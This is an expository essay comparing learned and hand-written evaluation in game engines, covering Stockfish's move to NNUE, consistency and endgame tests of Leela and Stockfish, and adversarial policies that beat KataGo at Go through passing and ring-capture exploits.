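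AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at a minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Extra thinking time also helped AlphaZero more than Stockfish. But the two programs differed in evaluation, search method and hardware. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised machine-learning chips, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads of an ordinary processor, with a gigabyte of memory for positions it had already searched. Testing the argument would have required running AlphaZero's network inside an alpha-beta search, and the paper reports no such experiment.

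The claim about alpha-beta is too strong if taken literally, because an isolated error often stops within a level or two. If one of Black's 30 replies leads to a position that the network badly overrates for White, Black chooses another reply and the error goes no further. If the network underrates a position for White, Black will choose it, but White can avoid the move that allows it if an equally good one is available. An error that affects every reply to a move is much more likely to reach the root, and averaging does not remove that kind of error either.

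Still, if the argument is right, a network should help alpha-beta search less than its average error suggests. Its advantage over a hand-written evaluation should also shrink as the search grows and reaches more of the positions the network misjudges worst.

### A network inside alpha-beta search

The test came with NNUE, a small network that programmers first developed for shogi. The letters, in reverse, stand for "efficiently updatable neural network". In the original design, each input stands for one piece on one square, combined with the square of a king. The first layer adds up a list of numbers for every input that is switched on:

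h = b + Σ W_i

W_i is the list of weights for input i, the sum runs over all the active inputs, and b is a constant. A knight move from g1 to f3 switches one input off and another on. The program subtracts the weights for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3 to get the new h without repeating the rest of the sum. A capture needs one more subtraction. A king move takes more computation because it changes many inputs at once. The later layers are small enough to recalculate for each position.

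The network was still slower than the hand-written formula. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish searched more than 50 million positions a second with the network, about half its previous speed.

*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, says the network was trained on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions, so it learned to predict what a search would find. It also reports two large tests against the hand-written evaluation.

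| Conditions | Network wins | Draws | Network losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 |
| 8 threads, 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 |

The second test gave both sides about 16 times as much processor time. The network's Elo lead hardly changed, even though draws became more common, which tends to compress rating differences. Its wins per loss rose from 2.8 to 4.8. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction, because if more search had brought more of the network's worst errors to the root, the network should have lost a larger share of the decisive games.

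Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, appeared in September 2020. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a total gain of 130 Elo points over version 11.

A learned evaluation can therefore work very well inside alpha-beta search. In these tests, its more accurate evaluations helped more than its largest errors hurt, though those errors may still have weakened play. The tests also don't show whether the same network would have done even better with a search that averaged evaluations.

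### Why the hand-written code stayed until 2023

On 6 August 2020, the day they added the network, the developers restricted it to positions with fairly even material, for reasons of speed, and kept the old formula for the rest. The programmer's note on the change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), explains that the network was slower on most hardware, especially where material was unbalanced and the old formula could take a shortcut. The restriction is therefore not evidence that the network made wild errors in lopsided positions, which would have supported the AlphaZero argument.

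Accuracy also influenced which positions the developers gave the network, and it favoured using the network more. A few days later, they gave it more of the positions with many pawns because they considered these harder to judge, as Next Chess Move's *Adjust NNUE usage based on number of pawns in position* records. In May 2021 they increased its share again and found that better evaluation made up for the lost speed.

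By July 2023 the engine used the old formula only in positions that a large material difference had nearly decided. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives the developers' reasons for deleting it. The code made up about a quarter of the engine, and attempts to use it to improve the network or the search had failed. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by an estimated 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points, and the developers expected the loss to shrink with longer thinking time. Version 16.1, released in 2024, was the first without the hand-written evaluation.

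Some users objected to the removal of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation. In a forum thread titled *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023), amchess, a developer of the rival engine ShashChess, called the network a black box. The old evaluation had about a dozen terms, such as king safety and passed pawns, that match ideas in chess books. A programmer could switch them off one by one to imitate a weaker player, and a student could compare the two evaluations to see where the network departed from familiar principles. Another participant replied that Stockfish's purpose is to be strong, and that it is hard to justify testing and maintaining code that adds no strength.

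The objection is about how easily people can understand errors, not how many errors occur. Readable terms, such as those in Shannon's formula, let a person trace a bad score to its source. They help less with a fortress, where the error usually comes from a missing term.

### How much weaker was the hand-written evaluation?

Stockfish 16 was the last release to contain both evaluations, so testers could run each in the same program. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl (2025) played 14,000 games with the hand-written version, 1,000 against each of 14 opponents. The hand-written version reached a rating of 3484 and the network version reached 3779. With a 295-point rating gap, the stronger side can expect to score about 85%. The share of "bad draws" in Pohl's statistics was 21.9% with the hand-written evaluation and 9.2% with the network. He attributes the difference to the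 network's deeper positional understanding.

Joerg Oster, another forum member, objected that three years of work had fitted the search to the network, so the search no longer suited the hand-written evaluation. The records support this. Two days after the network arrived, a programmer wrote that the search now seemed far from its best settings, particularly in the parts that use the evaluation directly (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635*, 2020). One of these is futility pruning, which skips moves when the current score is so low that no likely change could make them worth playing. How much the score is likely to change depends on the evaluation.

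The initial gain of about 90 points, by contrast, is biased against the network, because developers had tuned the search of 2020 to the hand-written evaluation and the network was at an early stage. Neither figure isolates the effect of the evaluation, but both favour the network by a wide margin.

### The fortress returns

Removing the old formula left the engine without a fast way to score lopsided positions. In September 2023 the developers added a simple count of material, which the engine used at about 2% of leaves. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230903-0728* (2023) lists their safeguards against obvious blunders, such as not using the count in lines where the pieces only shuffled back and forth. The developers also added a little random noise, which had improved a program that counted only material by about 200 points. Like Beal and Smith's random scores, the noise favours positions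 with more moves to choose from.

In January 2024, Stockfish's developers began using a second, smaller network for this job, trained only on positions with a large material difference. When they had it score every position, it played 318 points worse than a network of the same size with ordinary training data, according to their note, which is reproduced in *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev* (Bandihole, 2024). A network can thus be useful on the kind of position it was trained on and very poor on others.

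The table shows how each change affected playing strength. The figures are calculated from published wins and losses, except the one for the small network's introduction.

| Introduced | Evaluation for lopsided positions | Effect in fast games | Effect in slower games |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | hand-written formula | +18 | +11 |
| September 2023 | material count | +2 | +2 to +3 |
| January 2024 | small network | +2 | +2 |
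| May 2026 | main network only | −3 | −0.5 |

The last row shows a loss. The developers report in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026) that removing the small network failed both of its tests, one of which ran to 386,998 games. They removed it anyway, mainly to avoid maintaining and training two designs. They also mention a test game in which the version with both networks seemed to misjudge a fortress. The material difference was above the threshold, so every position went to the small network.

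This is close to Rybka's mistake, but with a learned evaluation. A hand-written rule based on material count sent those positions to the small network, which had been trained narrowly. Together, these caused the same error in every position in the fortress.

Developers had already been working on such positions. The Stockfish team reports that version 18, released in 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points and handles fortresses and stalemates significantly better. Its network has new inputs that show which pieces are under threat. The search also uses correction history. When a search result differs from the evaluation's score, the engine records the difference and adjusts the scores of similar positions, such as those with the same pawn structure. This is meant to correct errors that similar positions share, but it can only work where the search finds the correct result.

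Version 19, also from 2026, gained up to 44 points more. The Stockfish team says retiring the small network made the engine stronger in positions where that network had underperformed. The new version has inputs for pairs of pawns, so people still choose some of the network's inputs. Its training data is hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish remains at the top of engine championships with a network inside alpha-beta search.

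### What ratings cannot detect

An Elo rating reflects average results, so a rare error barely affects it, however severe. If an engine misjudges one kind of fortress and so loses a game it should have drawn once in every thousand games, its score against an equal opponent falls by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point. The 100,000-game tests of removing the hand-written evaluation had margins of error of about one point either way, so they could not have detected a drop this small.

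Development tests also compare one version of Stockfish with another. If both misjudge the same fortress, neither is likely to aim for it, and one may fail to punish the other's mistake. Nakamura did aim for such positions. An opponent who knows how to reach positions the engine misjudges can make it lose most games instead of one in a thousand, and its rating does not show this weakness.

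## With the search held equal, which evaluation makes more mistakes?

Finding the rare errors that ratings miss requires testing individual positions, but nobody knows the correct score for most chess positions. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that contradict each other and tested engines on endgames and small games that computers have solved. Few of these tests run a hand-written and a learned evaluation in the same search.

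### Catching errors without knowing the answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses pairs of chess positions that must have the same value under the rules. If an engine scores one as winning and the other as level, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. More generally, a check needs a relation P between positions that guarantees a relation Q between their true values. Any pair that satisfies P but whose scores break Q proves an error. Passing the check proves much less, because an evaluation that scored every position as 0 would also be consistent.

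There were four checks:

- Forced move: when a player has only one legal move, playing it changes nothing, so the scores before and after should agree.
- Recommended move: a score is supposed to assume best play already, so it should hardly change after the engine's own best move.
- Mirroring: if White and Black exchange set-ups, the position is the same game with the colours swapped.
- Rotation and reflection: only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction. Without them, turning or reflecting the board leaves the value unchanged.

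Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for the first three checks and generated 200,000 artificial positions without pawns for the last. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). At 400 visits, two scores that should have matched differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of the rotation tests, 0.03% of the recommended-move tests, 0.01% of the forced-move tests and even fewer of the mirroring tests. Such errors can lose games. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because White could now go for mate.

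The researchers then repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. The table gives the share of positions in which the two scores differed by more than each threshold shown.

| Visits | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
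| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

With one visit, the score is the network's own. Search removes large contradictions much faster than small ones. Between the first row and the last, differences above 0.05 become about eight times rarer, and differences above 0.25 become more than 370 times rarer. If search had been carrying the network's worst errors to the top of the tree, the large differences should have been harder to remove than the small ones. But part of the improvement may come from the check itself, because a long search from the first position spends most of its visits below the recommended move. Both scores are then averages over many of the same positions, so they can agree while both are wrong.

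Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. For the rotation check, Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest contradictions, swaps pieces between them and makes small random changes. At 1,600 visits, differences above 0.75 turned up in 0.09% of the 50,000 positions it examined, against 0.01% of a random sample of the same size. Those percentages represent roughly 45 positions and five, so the ninefold ratio is only approximate, and two further runs found about 100 and 40. The engine's average consistency was the same throughout, since only the method of choosing positions had changed.

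### Stockfish's two evaluations side by side

Stockfish 15.1 still contained both its network and its hand-written formula, so Fluri and colleagues could put each through the same checks. They first matched the two versions for strength, by adjusting the node count until each scored about 50% against Leela at 400 visits. The network version needed about 81,000 nodes and the hand-written version about 4.1 million. (A later passage of the paper gives the larger figure as 1.4 million. The 4.1 million appears twice, so the other is probably a slip.)

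At equal strength, the hand-written version was more consistent. Differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.2% of its recommended-move tests, against 1.1% for the network. The rates were 0.2% against 0.9% for mirroring, 0.4% against 0.8% for forced moves, and 0.4% against 1.8% for rotation. But the hand-written version had searched about 50 times as many positions. To separate the effect of the evaluation from that of the larger search, the researchers reran the hand-written version with 81,000 nodes.

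| Check, at 81,000 nodes | Evaluation | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | network | 25.6% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| | hand-written | 23.2% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Mirroring | network | 25.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| | hand-written | 25.8% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Forced move | network | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| | hand-written | 25.0% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
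| Rotation | network | 7.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| | hand-written | 25.9% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

The hand-written evaluation lost its advantage. It did about as well as the network on recommended moves and mirroring, but clearly worse on forced moves and rotation. Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence that the number of nodes matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does.

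Giving both evaluations the same number of nodes does not make the conditions quite equal. The hand-written formula is faster, so it would search more positions in equal time. It also had to work in a search that developers had by then tuned to the network. The experiment leaves the question of amplification partly open, because nobody ran the network with 4.1 million nodes. The results show how much a longer search helps the hand-written evaluation, but not whether it helps the network as much.

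Stockfish's percentages also can't be compared with Leela's. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced mate, while Stockfish's scores, converted to the same scale, reach 1 or −1 once a win or loss looks likely enough. The same disagreement about a nearly won position can therefore appear larger in Stockfish, which inflates its share of large differences.

### Contradictions that come from the search

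Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They run a program on related inputs and test whether the outputs are related as they should be. Méndez and colleagues applied it to Stockfish 15 in a 2023 article. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that they tested more than 40,000 positions and found deviations for every relation they tried. A new relation, that replacing a piece with a stronger one should never lower its owner's score, produced very few violations.

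The searches in that study went only 10 half-moves deep, and many of the positions were random or came from chess problems. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues first reproduced the result in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. With the colours swapped, about 10% of pairs failed even under the loosest tolerance, meaning that their scores differed by more than a pawn and by a large amount relative to their size. With only positions from real games, the figure fell to about 1%. The researchers then searched 21,000 positions from Lichess games to a depth of 20 half-moves. In reflected pairs, differences of more than 0.3 pawns almost disappeared.

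On the original mixture of positions, deepening the search from 10 half-moves to 15 or 20 made the colour-swap failures slightly more common. Contradictions appeared and disappeared as the search deepened. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns instead of the same 0.66. The two scores agreed at depth 19 and again from depth 25 to depth 30. But in a sample of 200 realistic positions, with up to 15 minutes of search, Martin and colleagues always found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped.

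They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. That order depends on the names of the squares, so it changes when the board is reflected. Plain alpha-beta search would return the same score in either order, but Stockfish takes shortcuts, so a different order can make it search different positions. When the researchers changed Stockfish to list the moves of both boards in matching order, most of the differences vanished. They consider this a normal property of the search, not a bug.

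When an engine scores mirrored boards differently, the error therefore belongs to the whole program, and the evaluation may cause only part of it. The evaluation still contributes, because a change of route matters only if the positions along the two routes get conflicting scores. But these tests measure how stable an engine's scores are, and a stable score can be wrong. An engine that scores a fortress wrongly will usually make the same error on its mirror image and pass the test.

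### Endgames with known answers

Tablebases avoid this problem because they list the result of perfect play for every position with few enough pieces. In the University of Alberta thesis *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) tested Leela on three- and four-piece endgames. The test covered every position in which a move could turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Only such moves counted as mistakes, so choosing a slower win did not.

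Haque compared a strong network with a weak one from early in training, and ran each with four amounts of search. With no search, Leela plays the move to which its policy network gives the highest probability. The totals below cover nine endgames, which together contain 20.7 million positions.

| Visits | Mistakes with the weak network | Mistakes with the strong network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,062,448 | 47,586 |
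| 400 | 171,949 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

A search of 1,600 visits cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 26 and the strong network's by a factor of more than 500, so search removed a larger share of the better network's mistakes. These endgames suit search particularly well because many lines soon end in mate. The mistakes that remained after 400 visits were in positions where the win, or the punishment for a wrong move, was many moves away.

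*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, reports a similar test of the two engines that also included samples of five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Adding a 400-node search, which the researchers tried on four sets of positions, greatly improved both engines and narrowed the gap between them, though Leela stayed ahead. The researchers set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, which holds Stockfish below its full strength, so the figures may overstate its mistakes.

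Both engines used networks, so the study doesn't show how a hand-written evaluation would have done. It does show that a learned evaluation's mistakes can cluster in one kind of position. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, Stockfish missed the win in only 0.26% of won positions. In 87% of those failures White was attacking the pawn, compared with 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish handled correctly. According to the study, human players usually take such a pawn and leave the opponent with a bare king.

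### When a little search overturns a correct move

In Haque's positions, search very rarely replaced a correct move from the policy network with a wrong one. At 400 visits the strong network made 714 mistakes, and Haque found that the policy had also been wrong in most such cases. Search therefore replaced fewer than 357 correct moves with wrong ones, about one position in 58,000, and corrected at least 46,872 wrong moves.

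Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, the shorter article behind the thesis, work through an example in which each side has a king and one pawn. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4, while moving the king to b3 only draws. These are the network's outputs for the two moves:

| Move | True result | Probability from the policy network | Value of the position after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
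| Pawn to d4 | win | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| King to b3 | draw | 0.348 | 0.146 |

The policy gives the winning move, d4, a slightly higher probability, but the drawing move has a slightly higher value. If Leela applies the PUCT rule with c_puct = 1 and has given each move 200 of the first 400 visits, the policy adds only 0.0008 more to d4's score than to the drawing move's, while the values differ by 0.04. As the search runs longer, the choice between the moves depends more on their values.

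In this position they stayed wrong for some time, because the network scored the early positions of the winning line as close to a draw. Leela chose the king move in searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits the search reached positions that the network scored above 0.99, and the average for d4 jumped. Leela played d4 from 2,700 visits on. The win was 33 half-moves long. In another position, with a queen on each side, Leela abandoned the correct move at 400 visits and returned to it at 800.

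Haque and colleagues conclude that a small search can do harm where the value errors are large, and that a deep search eventually corrected this in the endgames they analysed. The averaging in MCTS did not protect against the error, because the positions just below d4 shared it. But these cases do not quite fit the definition of amplification, because Leela ignores its value estimates when it does no search. The first few hundred visits therefore introduce those estimates as well as more calculation.

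A test in Go comes closer. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used endgame puzzles in which the board divides into separate small fights, so an exact solver can find every winning move. The hardest set had 22 puzzles, each of which White wins by half a point. KataGo's strong network solved 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the researchers doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall. With a weaker network, it rose steadily, but only to about 60%.

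In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. It gave both winning and losing moves high chances of winning and could not tell them apart. In another puzzle, nearly all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that KataGo estimated its chance of winning this second puzzle at 30–34%, although the position was won, and that it did not find the winning move even after 200,000 visits.

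In these Go puzzles, more search with the same network sometimes led to worse moves. But there were only 22 puzzles, so each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points, and Husna and Müller think that chance often decided whether KataGo picked a winning move. The puzzles are also decided by half a point, which KataGo's value estimates could not resolve. Leela could overcome such problems in chess endgames because its search reached positions that were obviously won, but the longer searches in the Go puzzles found nothing so clear.

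### Positions that training rarely reached

A network learns from the positions that come up in its training games, so it sees few of the positions that strong players avoid. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the effect in noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every legal position. They trained a small version of AlphaZero until it played perfectly. Its value estimates were still badly wrong in many positions, and the errors were largest in positions that training had seldom or never reached. In some positions the policy picked a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

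The researchers measured squared error, so confidently predicting a loss in a won position gives an error of almost 4. AlphaZero's average error on unfamiliar positions was 1.44, worse than always answering 0, which never gives an error above 1. Nearly all of the largest errors disappeared when the researchers started the training games from random positions instead of the empty board, so the main cause was thin coverage of positions in training.

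None of this affected AlphaZero's results, because in normal play its search avoided the positions it misjudged. To find such positions in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play the move it ranked lowest. In 100,000 games of Connect Four, they found 52,768 different late positions with a squared error above 1.

A hand-written formula can also be wrong about strange positions, which its designers may never have considered. But a material count works the same way whether or not anyone has seen the position before. Its errors depend on which features it leaves out, while a network's errors also depend on which positions its training games covered. Ordinary games seldom reveal this difference.

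AlphaZero also uses search in its training games, which can keep an error in place because its policy network learns to imitate the search results, including any misjudgements. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) studied this in Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Chomp, two players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. Perfect play depends on a number g that each position has, which is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the g of any position one move ahead. A player wins by always leaving the opponent a position with g = 0. Two positions can look almost the same but differ in g, so roughly judging who is ahead helps little.

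Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero on each game and compared its moves with those of an exact solver, both in full games and in positions reached by random moves. They also trained a second version with the same search, using the solver's best moves as extra training targets for the policy network.

| Game | Version | Moves matching the solver, full games | Moves matching the solver, random positions |
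|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | standard | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | with solver's moves | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | standard | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | with solver's moves | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | standard | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | with solver's moves | 100% | 82.9% |

The standard version had at least one mismatch in each of its 180 full games. Some of those in Connect Four may have been harmless, because the solver prefers faster wins and a slower win would count as a mismatch. There were only 34 to 56 random positions per game, so those percentages are rough. Still, the second version did better in every row with the same search, which suggests that much of the standard version's error came from what it had learned from its own searches.

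## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

Some of the errors that rarely show up in ordinary games are large enough to lose a won game, and an opponent can learn to trigger them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to do this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program beats KataGo in almost every game but loses to human amateurs.

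### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group is removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

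A Go game ends after two passes in a row. Each side scores its stones plus the empty points that only its stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points in these matches for moving second. People usually stop before they have captured everything, and they agree to remove dead groups, those that can't escape or become safe, before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, leave every uncaptured stone on the board, so one dead stone can prevent the player who surrounds it from scoring a large empty area. Wang and colleagues used a variant that removes dead stones only where the surrounding group would survive even if its owner passed on every turn.

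### No hand-written program to compare

A formula for scoring Go positions would have to predict which groups will survive, and that can depend on stones at the other end of the board. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally with repeated threats to capture it, often for dozens of moves. The group escapes if it reaches a friendly stone and dies if it reaches the edge. Programmers can code a test for ladders, as KataGo's author did, but nobody has combined such tests into a strong evaluation of the whole board.

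GNU Go, which relies mainly on hand-coded knowledge, ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. (Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks count up from there.) Pachi, an open-source program that uses MCTS, reaches 2 dan. In figures that Wang and colleagues collected, a replica of AlphaZero with 800 visits rates 2,099 Elo points above GNU Go. With that gap, GNU Go would be expected to win about one game in 180,000.

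The attacks on KataGo show how a learned evaluation fails, but Go has no hand-written evaluation of equal strength to attack in the same way. Researchers therefore cannot repeat in Go the comparison that Stockfish's two evaluations allowed in chess.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of using self-play. They kept training data only from the adversary's turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

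The adversary uses a modified MCTS. On its own turns in the search tree, it chooses moves with the usual PUCT rule and its own network. On KataGo's turns, it samples a move from the policy that KataGo's network outputs for the position. It averages value estimates only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, along with the results of finished games.

This changes which moves look good. Ordinary search gives a trap a poor score if the opponent has a good answer to it. In the adversary's search, if KataGo's policy gives the right answer a probability of only 5%, about 95% of the simulations that reach that position continue with a wrong answer, so the trap scores well. The method requires KataGo's outputs for any position the adversary submits, but not KataGo's weights. It also treats KataGo as a player that does not search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo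 searches.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so it trained first against an early version. This was possible because KataGo's developers publish the networks from its whole training history. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the main KataGo network it attacked.

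Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats, since that would point to a specific weakness in KataGo. They would not have counted training a better Go player as a successful attack.

### The passing attack

The first adversary trained against KataGo playing without search. Without search, KataGo is still about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

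The adversary takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. By human standards, KataGo has an easy win. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones deprive KataGo of most of the territory it seemed to have.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its final move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. The game ended one move later, and KataGo lost by an average of 86.26 points. The adversary's network, which had been trained on such games, predicted the score with a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo. Neural networks can evidently evaluate these positions accurately if their training covers them.

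Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that KataGo would have won these games under realistic scoring, because people would remove the dead stones. But KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games more often than on any other single set, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it pass as people do. KataGo failed at its objective of winning under the rules it was playing by.

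Still, a little search greatly reduces this weakness. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to a program that played random moves and passed whenever passing would win. The network became much harder to beat when it searched with four visits. The more sophisticated trained adversary stopped winning when the newer KataGo used 32 visits.

To confirm that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. The researchers trained a second adversary against this patched version, and the new adversary found a more serious error.

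### The cyclic attack

The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and all 1,000 against the original. It also won most of its games when KataGo searched for up to ten million visits per move. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's but less than 2% as many games, because the later games were against versions of KataGo that searched heavily, so each took more computing power.

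An expert player on the team analysed a typical win, in which KataGo had Black and used 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90%.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement the group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary plays near the edges and leaves KataGo the centre.
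3. KataGo surrounds the small group. The surrounding stones join up into a ring, a single group that loops round and connects to itself.
4. From move 74, the adversary begins to surround the ring as well. This takes more than 100 moves.
5. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The expert thinks that someone who had played for a few months might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere.
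6. At move 189, the adversary closes the trap. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo can no longer save the ring or win.

In most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until late in the game. It often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change more gradually.

The adversary relies almost entirely on this one capture to win. In the sample games on the researchers' page *Cyclic attack*, it wins by between 47.5 and 167.5 points and loses by between 127.5 and 282.5. The expert also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost. It had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them, but in four it failed to make the capture when it had the chance. One reason was that its search modeled KataGo as not defending.

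The strategy fails against people. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The adversary also played the public on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a person's. But it had also done poorly against KataGo networks that it had not trained to beat, so Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

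### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting KataGo's replies in these games. The win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and a 17-kyu player would normally have no chance.

People do much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He built a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the program's ring of stones from the outside, and secured the capture before the program defended. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

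Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

Nakamura had similarly steered Rybka into blocked positions, but chess players found that weakness themselves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the rings until a program trained to beat KataGo did.

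### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo's author, David Wu, suggests that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is mainly convolutional, so each layer updates a point from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a stone therefore spreads one point per layer. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to a running total and pass the total to the next stone.

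This works along a line, because the total never returns to a stone that has already contributed. In a ring it does. Suppose 12 stones surround a 2 × 2 block, the smallest ring that can do so, and have three liberties between them. A total passed clockwise gets back to its starting point after 12 steps and stands at three. If nothing stops it, it reaches six after 24 steps and nine after 36, so the ring looks far safer than it is. (The example is invented, and nobody has shown that KataGo's network performs exactly this calculation.)

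KataGo receives some liberty counts as hand-coded inputs, but according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, these mark only groups with one, two or three liberties. The network must work out larger counts itself. This is consistent with the fact that KataGo's estimates often collapse when the ring is nearly out of liberties.

Self-play does little to correct the error. Wu estimates that fewer than one natural game in a thousand contains a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons. A counting method that fails only on such rings is right nearly all the time, so training is unlikely to replace it with a more complicated one. Both players in a self-play game also use the same network, so if it scores the ring as safe, neither player's search will favour attacking it.

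Tests on edited positions support the link with rings. Wu found that the misjudgement generally disappears if he breaks the ring, even when the inner group remains completely surrounded. Wang and colleagues tested pairs of positions that differed by the colour or place of one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. The change did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, and it shifted the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently in two of the pairs.

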